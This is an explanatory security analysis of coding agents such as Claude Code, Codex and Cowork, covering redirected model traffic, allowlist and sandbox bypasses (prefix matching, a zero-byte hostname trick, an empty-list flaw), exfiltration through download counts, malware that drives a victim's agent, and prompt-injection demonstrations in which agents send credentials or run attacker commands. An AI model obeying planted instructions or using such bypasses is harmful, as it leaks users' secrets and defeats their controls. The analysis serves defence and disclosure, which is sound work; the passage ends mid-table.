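More people can usually change a tool's configuration than its code, and some of them may never have had access to the machine. Claude Code reads the address of the server that receives its language model requests from configuration, and does not check it against a list of approved hosts. Companies may legitimately use their own server for these requests, as Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* explains. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) describes tests in July in which a settings file inside a project could change the address, and Claude Code then sent the user's sign-in credential to the new server.

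The attacker only needed to get a change accepted into a project that the developer had already trusted or that was inside a trusted folder. The developer would then download the change during normal work. Backslash Security found that the client didn't ask about trust at all in scripted use, where no one is present to answer. In January, Anthropic had closed a related gap in which the client contacted the new address before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic rated the new report "Informative".

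An approved-host list on the remote-control channel doesn't cover this connection, but a false server here could also do harm. It would receive the contents of the conversation, and its replies could contain requests to run commands. Unlike a false controller, it couldn't approve those requests, so the permission rules on the machine would still provide some protection.

Anthropic restricts who may configure the route and certificate trust in some situations. Anthropic says that when Claude Desktop manages the connection to the model provider, the client ignores such settings in a project's own files, so that a downloaded project can't redirect the session. Cloud sessions ignore certificate settings in any settings file, but some local sessions accept them from any settings file. A built-in key for the remote-control channel would make these differences less important for that channel, because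 none of the files could replace the key.

An attacker who can start the client might still use the genuine relay by signing the client in to their own account and controlling it from their phone. Checking the name, certificate and key would not prevent this, because all three would be correct at every step. The session would at least pass through the vendor's servers, where the vendor could end it.

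### What inspection would lose

The main drawback of a built-in key is for companies that inspect encrypted traffic through a proxy. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* that every program making encrypted connections through such a proxy must trust the company's internal certificate authority, or it fails, often with an error that doesn't identify the cause.

From the client's point of view, this proxy does the same thing as the attacker in the café, except that the company's authority has been added to T. A client that accepts only the vendor's own key will correctly refuse the connection, because the machine at the other end isn't the vendor's.

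This kind of failure has caused trouble even without built-in keys. Codex once handled certificates separately for signing in, for model requests and for streaming, and according to Vaughan the resulting gaps hindered its adoption in companies. OpenAI has since given all of Codex's outbound connections the same support for company certificates. Cato Networks, which sells network security services, has a support page on the problem for Claude Code. Tools that don't use the operating system's certificate store may reject the company's certificate even after an administrator has installed it there. Adding the certificate through the tool's own settings fixes this. A support page can't show how common the failure is, but Anthropic considered the problem reason enough to change the client's default.

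With a built-in key, a company would have to exempt the remote-control channel from inspection or do without the feature. If it exempted the channel, it could no longer read instructions that arrive from outside and run on its developers' machines, which a security team might particularly want to see. Customers who reach Anthropic's models through another cloud provider or send model requests through their own gateway would lose nothing, because Anthropic doesn't currently offer them Remote Control. The built-in key would affect those who connect to Anthropic directly but through an inspecting proxy.

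The vendor could let a company add its own key to the client as an exception. If any user can add a key, an attacker running as that user can too, and the built-in key provides very little protection. If the client reads added keys only from a location that only administrators can write to, an attacker with an ordinary account can't add one, but any administrator, including a malicious one, still can. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for many companies, since they already trust their administrators with the whole machine.

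If the vendor loses the key, or has to retire it after a theft, every installed client will also refuse the replacement until it receives an update. Vendors usually deal with this by including a spare key from the start. Replacing the key would be less difficult for Claude Code than for most programs, because Anthropic listed ten releases between 10 and 18 April alone, but companies that hold back updates would have to plan for it.

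Signed instructions suit companies better because the proxy can open the connection and read each message without breaking the signature. Editing a message, for instance to remove confidential text, would break it, but the proxy could still block the whole message. Signing is more work for the vendor than adding a key to the connection, since the relay has to sign every instruction and approval, and the client has to reject anything unsigned, including control messages such as a change of permission rules.

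## Errors in matching names and in what a domain covers

The approved-host list for remote control determines whose instructions a client accepts. Coding agents also have allowlists that limit where they may fetch pages or send data, and several of these have failed. Some failures were programming mistakes that the vendor could fix. In others, the check worked, but approving a domain name permitted far more than intended.

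Client-side allowlists mainly guard against prompt injection, such as instructions on a web page to send passwords to an attacker's server. The attacker can't edit the client or its settings, at least at first, so it is very important that the check is correct.

Claude Code has two such lists. The first is a built-in set of hosts for its fetch tool, which the model uses to read web pages. The client fetches from these hosts without asking the user, but normally asks before it contacts any other new site. The second list belongs to the sandbox and limits the shell commands that the agent runs. Codex has a list of the second kind.

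### Reading a name from the wrong end

Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code's fetch tool checked only whether an address began with the name of a trusted domain. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives this as the cause of CVE-2026-24052. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a flaw.)

Control over a host name runs from right to left. Suppose the list contains the made-up name docs.vendor.example. The owner of vendor.example decides which names exist under it. In the same way, the owner of attacker.example can create any name that ends in .attacker.example, including

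docs.vendor.example.attacker.example

The old check would have accepted an attacker's domain that begins with the approved name. Server authentication wouldn't help, because the attacker owns that domain. The agent would contact the attacker's server without asking the user, and the request could carry data out.

OSV published its entry on 3 February 2026, after clients that update automatically had received the fix. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a severity score of 7.1 out of 10, which GitHub supplied.

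To prevent this mistake, the client should first extract the host from the address and then compare the whole of it. If an entry d should also cover the names beneath it, a host h matches when

h = d, or h ends with a dot followed by d.

The dot is necessary. Without it, an entry for vendor.example would also match notvendor.example, which somebody else could own.

In Codex, the person who writes the allowlist chooses how much of a domain each entry covers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a plain entry matches only that exact host, one wildcard pattern matches only a domain's subdomains, and another matches both the domain and its subdomains. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it.

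Users can still make a similar mistake in their own rules. Anthropic lets a rule for the fetch tool end in a wildcard, so it matches a name followed by anything. A company rarely owns its name under every possible ending, so the rule may also match a stranger's domain. The sandbox ignores wildcards in that position.

### Two programs that read one name differently

Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic from commands through a local proxy, which checks each requested host against the allowlist. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that a name could pass this check and still lead to a host that wasn't on the list.

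SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes Guan's explanation of the bypass. The hostname contained a zero byte, a character that some software uses to mark the end of text. The proxy checked past the zero byte and found an approved domain at the end of the hostname, but the operating system stopped at the zero byte and connected to the host named before it.

The proxy and the operating system interpreted the name differently. Comparing the end of the name was reasonable, and a stricter comparison of endings would have made no difference. A proxy can prevent this mismatch by refusing any name that contains a character host names don't allow. Ordinary host names use only letters, digits, hyphens and dots, so this check doesn't block legitimate requests. The proxy should also interpret the name once and use that result for both the comparison and the connection.

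The flaw in the filter lasted more than five months, but Guan and Anthropic disagree about when it was fixed. Guan says it lasted from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found the flaw before Guan reported it, that the fix appeared in public code on 27 March, and that it shipped in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate.

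Guan also objected that Anthropic had neither assigned a CVE number nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes. The complaint is reasonable even if Anthropic found the flaw first. Companies that delay installing updates need a way to learn that their version has a faulty filter, and few would look in a code repository's history.

An allowlist or blocklist entry can be ambiguous if it contains an IPv6 address, because colons appear within these addresses and also separate an address from a port number. If an ambiguous entry is in a blocklist, Claude Code blocks the destinations for every interpretation it can find. If it is in an allowlist, Claude Code never permits more than the user wrote and may drop the entry.

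### An empty list that allowed everything

Anthropic publishes Claude Code's sandbox code separately as sandbox-runtime. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 0.0.16. If a policy listed no allowed domains, sandbox-runtime did not properly enforce the network restrictions, so a program inside the sandbox could connect to the outside.

A user who sets an empty list of allowed domains presumably wants commands to have no network access. An allowlist needs no special rule for this, because no host can be on an empty list. The danger is that the software may treat an empty list as an unset policy.

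A program should record "no policy" and "a policy that allows nothing" as different values, and refuse the connection if it can't tell which applies. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The programmers should also test the empty list separately, because a test that lists one host and tries to reach another would pass even if the program treated an empty list as no policy.

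According to SecurityWeek, the fix came out on 26 November 2025. GitLab's entry followed on 4 December and rates the severity at only 2.3 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has local access and high privileges. That score makes sense for an ordinary program but understates the risk for an agent, because a prompt injection could get the agent to run the attacker's command. Stopping such a command from sending data out is one of the main reasons to use a network sandbox.

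Guan also criticised how users learned of this flaw. The CVE named a component most of them had never heard of, rather than Claude Code. A team that used the affected configuration between 20 October and 26 November had no warning that its network restrictions were effectively off.

In the current version of Claude Code, the sandbox's allowlist starts empty, and the client asks the user about each new domain, or refuses it if the user or administrator has chosen a strict list. In Codex, an unset list allows no external destinations, but the filter is off by default. OpenAI notes that if a user turns on network access for commands without turning on the filter, those commands get unrestricted access. Similarly, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting tells it to exit. Both companies document this behaviour, so it isn't a bug, but it means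 that access isn't always refused when a restriction is missing.

### Many publishers under one name

Even when the client matches names perfectly, it verifies only that a request is going to an approved host, not who wrote the page the agent will read there.

After Claude Code's source code became public in March 2026, Ong and Vikati reported in *Claude Code's Leak* that the fetch tool's built-in list of pre-approved hosts had 89 entries, one of them a duplicate. Most were documentation sites for programming languages, databases and similar tools. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and data.

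The entry for Hugging Face covered the entire host. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*, it lacked a restriction on the path, the part of a web address after the host name that identifies a page or file. Without that restriction, the client treated a stranger's files as official documentation. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the automatic approval also bypassed the user's limits on which tools the agent could use. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. GitLab's advisory is dated 17 June 2026.

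The fetch tool only reads pages from these hosts, but even reading could leak a secret. Each request to the server identifies a particular file, and Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads. An attacker could plant instructions that make the agent fetch the attacker's files in a pattern that encodes a secret, then recover the secret from the download counts. This channel is slow, but it could be enough for something as short as a password.

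The attacker first had to get text into the agent's context, which is what the model reads while it works. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 6.0, and GitLab rates it at 6.5 under an older version of the same scoring system. Both scores count as medium.

A vendor can repair an entry like this by limiting it to a trusted publisher's path, or by removing it so that the client asks the user again. Some of the entries that Ong and Vikati found were already limited this way. For another site where anyone can publish code, the list included only Anthropic's own area, so Anthropic's programmers evidently knew about shared hosts but missed this one. The client also needs to compare paths as carefully as names, since an entry for /vendor should not match /vendor-copy.

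Better matching code can't solve the wider problem, because a host name doesn't show who may publish there. A documentation site that is safe to approve today might add user pages next year, and the client would keep fetching from it without prompting the user. Someone who knows how each site works has to keep reviewing the 88 distinct entries.

Codex avoids part of the problem because its web search, by default, returns material from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI presents the index as a way to reduce prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. The index should also make a channel based on download counts much harder to use, because reading a stored copy doesn't send a request to the original site. However, the stored copy may be out of date.

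### Everything else an approved name permits

A host may also do different things for different account holders. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine. Its allowlist has to include Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how an outside researcher used this permission to get data out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved.

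Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination. Approving a host permits everything that a request to that host can do. For Anthropic's interface, this included storing files in any account whose key the agent had.

To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It decrypts requests to Anthropic's API and passes on only those that carry the access token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put the check on the user's side because its server can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, and the attacker's request would have arrived as a normal upload with a valid key.

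Adding a host to an allowlist can also expose a credential. Claude Code can hide an access token from sandboxed commands by giving them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in outgoing requests. If the user doesn't specify which hosts should receive the token, the proxy usually inserts it in requests to any allowed domain. A domain that the user added so that a command could download a file may then be able to receive the token too.

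An approved name could also resolve to the user's own machine, which is a form of the redirection described earlier. Some services there accept any request because they were designed for local programs only. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused an allowed name that resolves only to local addresses, unless the user has also allowed the address. It skips this check when a company's proxy handles the connection, because that proxy looks up the name.

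OpenAI describes a similar check in Codex as "best-effort". A name might resolve to a public address when Codex checks it and to a private one when the connection opens. To rule this out, Codex would have to connect to the address it had checked. If an attacker may control name lookup, OpenAI recommends adding restrictions at a lower layer, such as a company's network.

### Filters inside the agent and outside the sandbox

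The fetch tool's filter is part of the client and receives the full address the model requested. It can therefore allow one publisher's pages on a shared host and require approval for the rest. This helps against a prompt injection that tells the model to fetch a page from an attacker's site.

But the filter applies only to the fetch tool, so the same planted text could lead the model to send the data with a shell command instead. The filter also wouldn't stop someone who can alter the client, for the same reason that an approved-host list wouldn't.

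The sandbox's proxy can stop hostile code as well as a misled model. The agent might, for example, install a software package with a hidden script that tries to send the user's files to an attacker. On Linux, the operating system gives a sandboxed command no direct network connection. On a Mac, it blocks nearly every connection except the one to the proxy. Anthropic explains that a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect, even to a host on the allowlist.

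The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the script can't edit or bypass it. That nearly meets Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor. The proxy has a worse record on the third, complete verification, since both Guan's flaw and the empty-list flaw were in Anthropic's own filtering code. Anthropic likewise says of the Cowork incident that the isolation software it had adopted from others was dependable and that its custom proxy failed.

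The proxy usually has less information than the fetch filter. By default it doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can read the requested host but not the path or the account. It could not have told a trusted publisher's files on Hugging Face from an attacker's. An experimental setting lets it decrypt requests.

Many parts of Claude Code also run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's allowlist doesn't limit them. These include the fetch tool, the tools that read and edit files, and local MCP servers. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may try to run it again outside the sandbox, subject to the permission rules, unless the user or an administrator has turned this off. Running the entire client in a container or virtual machine puts all these parts behind one boundary.

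The sandbox inherits the fetch permissions that users save. A developer who permanently allows the agent to read pages from a site therefore also allows shell commands to send data there, which users may not expect. The sandbox does not inherit the fetch tool's built-in hosts. Ong and Vikati found a warning in the source code that this is deliberate, because some of those hosts accept file uploads.

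Whether the filter prompts the user for approval or blocks the request outright can matter as much as where it runs. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt came from the user, so there was little in its source to mark it as an attack.

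If the agent had tried the upload from inside the sandbox and the outside server was not on the list, a proxy that refuses unlisted hosts would have blocked it. A proxy that asks the user for approval would have left the decision to the employee the researcher had just deceived. Refusing unlisted hosts makes ordinary work less convenient, because a command that needs a new host will fail until somebody adds it to the list.

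## Does it matter if the attacker is already on the machine?

Anthropic closed Holmwood's bug bounty report on Remote Control because the attack required local code execution, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs on the developer's machine. Holmwood argued that features like Remote Control make attacks easier to carry out and systems harder to secure, even if they don't give attackers their initial access.

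Anthropic also declined a report about Claude Cowork for the same reason. Other software companies follow a similar rule, and there is a good argument for it.

### What Armadin found in Cowork

On Windows, a background service passes commands to the virtual machine where Cowork runs its code. The service accepts commands only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how Armadin, a security company, got past this check.

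Armadin couldn't forge the signature, so it got a genuine Anthropic program to load a file it had written. Armadin's code then ran inside a signed program, and the service accepted it. The researchers worked out the service's undocumented commands from its logs and error messages. They found that the service passed on two parts of a request without checking them. One let a command run as any user inside the virtual machine, including root. The other replaced the list of domains the command could contact. With a single request, Armadin sent the virtual machine's password file to an outside server.

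The service also relied on each client to stay within its own session. MITRE's address program has the same flaw, because its server relies on the client to follow a rule.

Armadin reported all this on 20 March 2026. Anthropic replied four days later that the report didn't qualify, because the attacker would already need to be able to run code on the computer. Armadin published its findings on 1 July.

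### The airtight hatchway

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, names reports like these after a scene in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In the scene, Ford has thought of a way out, but it requires being on the other side of an airtight hatchway that has just sealed behind them. *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (wiert.me, 2025) quotes the passage.

Chen's latest example, in The Old New Thing's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026), is a report that an attacker could turn off two Windows security features by changing certain settings. Only administrators can change those settings, which exist to let them set the policy. Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because someone inside can open the door. Such reports are so common that Chen wrote the essay before noticing that an earlier one had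 made the same point.

The argument applies to a coding agent because operating systems give most permissions to user accounts. A program that an attacker starts under the developer's account can open the same files and contact the same servers as the agent. A false controller therefore can't order the agent to do anything the attacker's own program couldn't do.

Removing the remote-control feature wouldn't change this. The attacker could write a short script that starts the agent and gives it prompts, or install ordinary remote-access software. Chen made this point in a 2010 essay with the same title, about a report that blamed one software component for letting attackers overwrite files on a web server. The attack worked only if the server already let strangers upload scripts and run them with full rights. Any other component that could write files would have worked just as well, and Chen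 named one that would have worked better.

Browser makers take the same position. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that someone who can run software as the user can change the browser's files and settings, read the user's data and email it to themselves. No application can reliably defend against this, so Chromium leaves such attacks out of its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to stop. It also leaves out remotely controlled malware. Microsoft Edge's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* lists local attacks among the reports that earn no reward.

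Chrome applies this reasoning even to the keys it has built in for some websites. It ignores those keys when a site's certificate comes from an authority that the user or an administrator has added. The Chromium project acknowledges that malware can exploit this, but accepts it because anyone who can add an authority already controls the client. A coding agent with a relay key that no setting could override would therefore be stricter than Chrome.

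### Where the argument stops

The argument holds only if the attacker gains no new permissions. Chromium makes an exception for flaws in Chrome that give someone already on the machine higher privileges, and may treat these as valid vulnerabilities.

Cowork's Windows service had a flaw that seems to fit this exception. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44470*, the service ran as SYSTEM, a Windows account with far more rights than an ordinary user, and did not check that a folder it used was real. Such flaws can let an ordinary user make a privileged program change files that the user couldn't change directly. This one received a CVE number, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.3834.0, which is older than the version Armadin tested.

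An attacker would normally need local code execution to exploit that flaw too, so that requirement alone can't disqualify a report. It also matters what the attacker can do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

Some permissions also belong to a program rather than an account. A Mac, for example, can prompt the user before a program reads certain folders and store the answer for that program. An attacker who controlled an approved program might be able to read folders that new malware couldn't.

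Armadin's attack exploited a permission of this kind, since the Cowork service accepted commands only from programs signed by Anthropic. But it isn't clear how much the attacker gained. The virtual machine's main purpose is to keep Claude away from the rest of the computer, where Armadin's attack began. An attacker there can usually read the user's files and contact any server without entering the virtual machine. Full rights inside the virtual machine would matter more if it held another user's session or were a good place to hide.

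### Hiding behind a trusted program

Attackers often use tools that are already installed and that the owner trusts, a practice known as living off the land. Holmwood expected them to use Claude Code this way, because security staff may pay less attention to a signed program that developers run every day than to new malware.

The best evidence for this comes from VS Code's Remote Tunnels feature, which lets a developer work on one machine from another through Microsoft's cloud, much as Remote Control does through Anthropic's relay. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that a Chinese espionage group called Stately Taurus had used VS Code to get a foothold in the networks of government bodies in Southeast Asia. A researcher had described the technique in 2023, but this was the first time Unit 42 had seen it used in an attack.

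Other groups have used it too. Wiz describes a campaign, probably also Chinese, against business IT providers in southern Europe in June and July 2024. The attackers broke in through flaws in the companies' web servers, then used VS Code's tunnels to avoid detection. Daily Security Review's *Operation Dragon Whistle Uses VS Code Tunnels as C2* reports a campaign from May 2026 whose targets included a Chinese university. Those attackers began with targeted phishing emails and used the tunnels to send their traffic through Microsoft's cloud, which company security systems tend to trust.

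These cases weaken the claim that one remote-access tool is as good as another, because all these attackers could have installed their own software but chose a trusted developer tool instead.

But an attacker who uses a trusted program may still be noticed. Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* describes an intrusion in August 2025 in which the attacker downloaded VS Code to the victim's machine, probably to create a tunnel. Turning on the tunnel set off an alert, because several groups had already abused the feature. If attackers began to use coding agents in the same way, security companies would presumably start to watch for that too.

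An approved-host list would not have stopped the tunnels that ran through Microsoft's cloud, because the connections went to the vendor's real servers.

The altered Claude Code extension is evidence on the other side. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the extension included Anthropic's official program, unchanged. The attacker's code was therefore running beside a genuine coding agent, but the attacker tried to set up SSH access instead of using the agent. Turning on SSH required administrator rights. The agent's remote-control channel wouldn't have required them, but neither would a simple program that connects out to the attacker's server.

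Cowork's virtual machine may give an attacker a better hiding place than either of these. Companies commonly install security software that monitors programs on each computer. Anthropic acknowledges that this software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which looks from outside like a single opaque process. Administrators can collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Armadin raised the same concern about putting virtual machines on non-developers' computers.

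Island's *Chromium's security blind spot* makes a similar complaint about browsers, that a local attack on a Chromium-based browser can last a long time without leaving noticeable traces. Island sells a competing browser, so it has a commercial reason to raise the issue. Its argument doesn't depend on the attacker gaining new permissions, because someone who can already read a user's files does more damage if they can keep doing it for months.

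### Attackers who describe what they want

An intruder normally needs tools to find and collect what is worth stealing. With a coding agent, they can describe the result they want and leave the agent to work out the steps.

Attackers tried something like this in August 2025, when malware got into Nx, a popular tool for building and testing software. According to Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, the malicious versions were available for just over five hours, and thousands of developers may have been exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports eight infected versions.

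Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that once a developer installed one of these versions, a script looked for coding agents on the machine. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it prompted the agent to search the machine for sensitive files. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to explore a machine and steal from it.

The Nx attack shows that attackers see a use for a victim's own agent. It also supports Chen's side, because it happened months before Claude Code had a remote-control channel. The malware started the agent locally with a prompt the attacker had written in advance, which anyone with local code execution could script.

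A live channel would let the attacker respond to what the agent does. If the agent refuses a request, the attacker can rephrase it, and if the agent finds a folder of customer records, the attacker can ask for more. A prompt written in advance has to work the first time on machines the attacker has never seen. Being able to respond is an advantage, but an attacker could get it from any remote connection that lets them type commands to the agent.

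Attackers may not need the victim's agent either. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced hacker who breached 14 companies and left most of the work to the agents. The hacker made some serious mistakes, so the agents didn't make up for all of the missing skill. An attacker can run an agent on their own computer and have it work through whatever access they have to the victim's machine. Using the victim's agent mainly charges the usage to the victim's subscription and makes the traffic look more ordinary.

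### Prompt injection as the way in

In its reply, Anthropic assumes that the attacker has already broken into the machine. An attacker might not need to break in if, as Holmwood argued, planted text can make a running agent start a second client for them. The April report doesn't demonstrate this attack.

Other researchers have demonstrated the first half, in which planted text gets an agent to run an attacker's command. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, that used a project that appeared harmless. As TechRadar describes it, the project's instructions told the user to install a package. When Claude Code ran the package, it got an error message that included a command to fix the problem, and it ran that command as a routine repair. The command fetched hidden instructions the attacker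 had stored elsewhere on the internet, and these opened a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, got a similar result from agents meant to find security flaws. The user only had to ask Claude Code or Codex to assess a third-party library. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* explains that the agent decided to run a script from the library as part of its analysis, and the script started the attacker's program.

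In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported live malware on a customer's machine that tried to use a file in the Downloads folder to take over the user's coding agent. Agents automatically follow instruction files in the folder where they start, and Forever Security says that visiting a website can be enough to put such a file on a computer. The user would presumably still have to start an agent somewhere it would read the file. This is weaker evidence of actual damage than the Nx attack, because Forever Security sells protection against such attacks and describes only an attempt.

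Prompt injection can therefore let an outsider run code locally, so "the attacker must already be on the machine" is a poor reason to ignore what the attacker could do from there. The second half of Holmwood's attack, in which the planted text connects a client to a false controller, has been argued but not demonstrated. It would probably have worked on the April client if the agent had followed the planted text, since starting a client with a different address took only one command.

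But the remote-control channel would probably add little for an attacker. In 0DIN's demonstration, the attacker already had a direct connection to the machine by that point and could run any command the developer could. The main advantage might be that a command that starts Claude Code looks more innocent to a developer who has to approve it.

Chromium treats prompt injection differently from other local attacks. It may count it as a security issue if text on a web page makes one of Chrome's AI features take an unintended action or leak information, but not if someone tricks the user into pasting in a malicious prompt. This makes sense because a web page's author has no permissions on the reader's computer, so the attack starts outside the security boundary.

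### A project file that redirected Claude Code

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe a case in which an outsider could redirect Claude Code's traffic without any earlier access. They sent the client's traffic through their own proxy to read it, and noticed that the client contacted Anthropic several times before the user had answered whether they trusted the project. Each request carried the user's full API key, which identifies the account and lets the holder spend its credit. Some requests also seemed to include file names and descriptions of recent changes.

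A settings file inside the project could change where these requests were sent. An attacker could publish a useful-looking project containing such a file, or include the file in a proposed change to someone else's project. When a developer downloaded the project and started Claude Code there, the client would immediately send the key to the attacker.

The key could expose more than one developer's work, because colleagues can share files in a workspace on Anthropic's service. Anthropic blocked downloads of files that users had uploaded but allowed downloads of files that Claude had produced. Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to copy an uploaded file and then downloaded the identical copy.

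Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 28 December and published a CVE on 21 January 2026. The client now makes no requests until the user has agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has since advised developers of similar products to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

The fix changed when the client uses the project's address, but a trusted project can still supply one. The fix therefore still allowed the attack that Backslash Security described in July, which relied on a change to a project the developer had already trusted. Both attacks involve the connection to the model, not the remote-control channel. An attacker who received these early requests had the user's key but couldn't approve actions on the user's machine.

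Donenfeld and Vanunu also found two flaws that let a project's files run commands on the developer's machine. In one, the commands ran after the developer accepted a vaguely worded trust prompt, and in the other they ran before the developer could read it. Anthropic fixed these flaws in August and September 2025, several months before it launched Remote Control.

Anthropic accepted all three reports, which is consistent with its answers to Holmwood and Armadin. Writing a project file doesn't give someone the right to run programs on a stranger's laptop or read the stranger's key, so these attacks crossed a security boundary.

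A more recent flaw could also be exploited from outside the machine. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises Plugin4Shell, which AIR Security disclosed in September and which affected Claude Code, Codex and two other agents. Marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they received matched it. An attacker could use this to run code on a user's machine without the user clicking on anything.

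### No boundary crossed, but more harm done

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attack through a coding agent's remote-control channel. This is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because the feature is less than a year old and an attacker using the vendor's genuine relay would look much like a developer working from a phone. Still, the attacker behind the altered extension had a genuine coding agent available eight months after Remote Control launched, and didn't use the channel.

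Chen's argument shows that no boundary was crossed, but it doesn't rule out added harm. An attacker crosses a boundary if taking over the agent lets them do something they couldn't do before. But the damage also depends on how much work each action takes and how long the attacker can continue before someone notices.

Suppose an attacker has malware on 500 laptops and can read all the email on them. Going through it by hand might take months, and most of it would be worthless. If each laptop has a coding agent that will read the email and pick out the passwords and contracts, the attacker might finish in a day. The attacker has access to the same email in both cases, but the victims are much worse off when the agent does the searching.

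Bug bounty reviewers have good reason to consider only whether an attack crosses a boundary. They can usually tell that from the report, whereas the added harm depends on what attackers choose to do and what other tools they have. Almost any useful feature saves an intruder some work, so if that were enough to earn a bounty, there would be no obvious limit on which reports qualified.

Product designers also have to weigh the added harm against the feature's value to users. Holmwood thought the ability to connect to any server was unnecessary, since most forms of Remote Control worked without it. Some people, including users of The Companion, did rely on it, but Anthropic had never documented or promised it. So it was reasonable for Anthropic to close the report and then restrict the feature.

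Anthropic's answer to Armadin is harder to defend. The Cowork service checks signatures to refuse other programs on the same computer, and it is supposed to limit which domains a command can reach. Armadin showed that those programs can bypass both checks. That may not deserve a bounty, since the programs could do most of the same damage elsewhere on the machine, but the service should still check every part of a request before passing it on.

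## Policies sent by a server but enforced by the client

Many companies want to set the rules for their developers' coding agents in one place. Anthropic offers server-managed settings for this. An administrator writes a policy on Anthropic's website, and the client downloads and enforces it. It is easy to miss that enforcement happens on the client, because the policy comes from a server that developers can't edit.

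Suppose a company forbids the agent to read files that hold passwords. Anthropic's server stores the rule and sends it to a developer's laptop. When the model later tries to read such a file, the client checks the request against the rule and refuses it. This makes the client the enforcement point, the place where a system checks a rule and can refuse a request. The file is on the laptop and can be opened without the server, so if the client skips the check, the agent reads the file. A vendor's server can apply rules to requests that reach it, but this request never does. MITRE's address program also left enforcement to the client.

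### From the console to the laptop

Server-managed settings come with Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, and only an organisation's Owners can edit them. A policy can forbid certain commands, stop developers from turning off permission requests, or run a company script after every file edit. It overrides the developer's own settings, with a few exceptions.

Each client requests the policy when it starts and about once an hour while a session is open. It saves a copy on disk for the next launch. Most changes take effect in a running session, but some, such as a new default model, require the developer to restart the client.

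An Owner can turn off Remote Control for the whole organisation, and Anthropic says this also disconnects existing sessions running version 2.1.286 or later. But each session disconnects only at its client's next hourly policy refresh. If the Owner acted because someone had stolen a developer's account, the thief might keep control of a session for most of an hour. Signing that developer out everywhere from the admin console should work faster, because it revokes the credentials without waiting for the client to refresh its policy.

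The policy reaches only clients that request it. A client receives the settings of whichever organisation owns the credential it signed in with. Keys from Anthropic's developer console belong to a separate organisation, so an automated job that uses such a key won't get the policy the company wrote for its employees. The client also skips the download if the developer has set it to use another cloud provider's models or a different server address. A developer who avoids the policy this way also loses Remote Control, at least in an unmodified client.

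Even when a policy reaches the client, it may cover less than an administrator expects. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a particular download program matches the command as the model writes it, so it misses other ways of starting the same program. Anthropic recommends limiting the sandbox's network access instead. A setting also has no effect in parts of the client that don't check it, as Holmwood found with the switch for Remote Control.

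### When the policy doesn't arrive

A system fails open if it carries on when it can't perform a check, and fails closed if it stops. An electronic lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which suits a fire exit but not a bank vault. Anthropic documents how Claude Code behaves in three situations:

| Situation | During the download | If the download fails |
|---|---|---|
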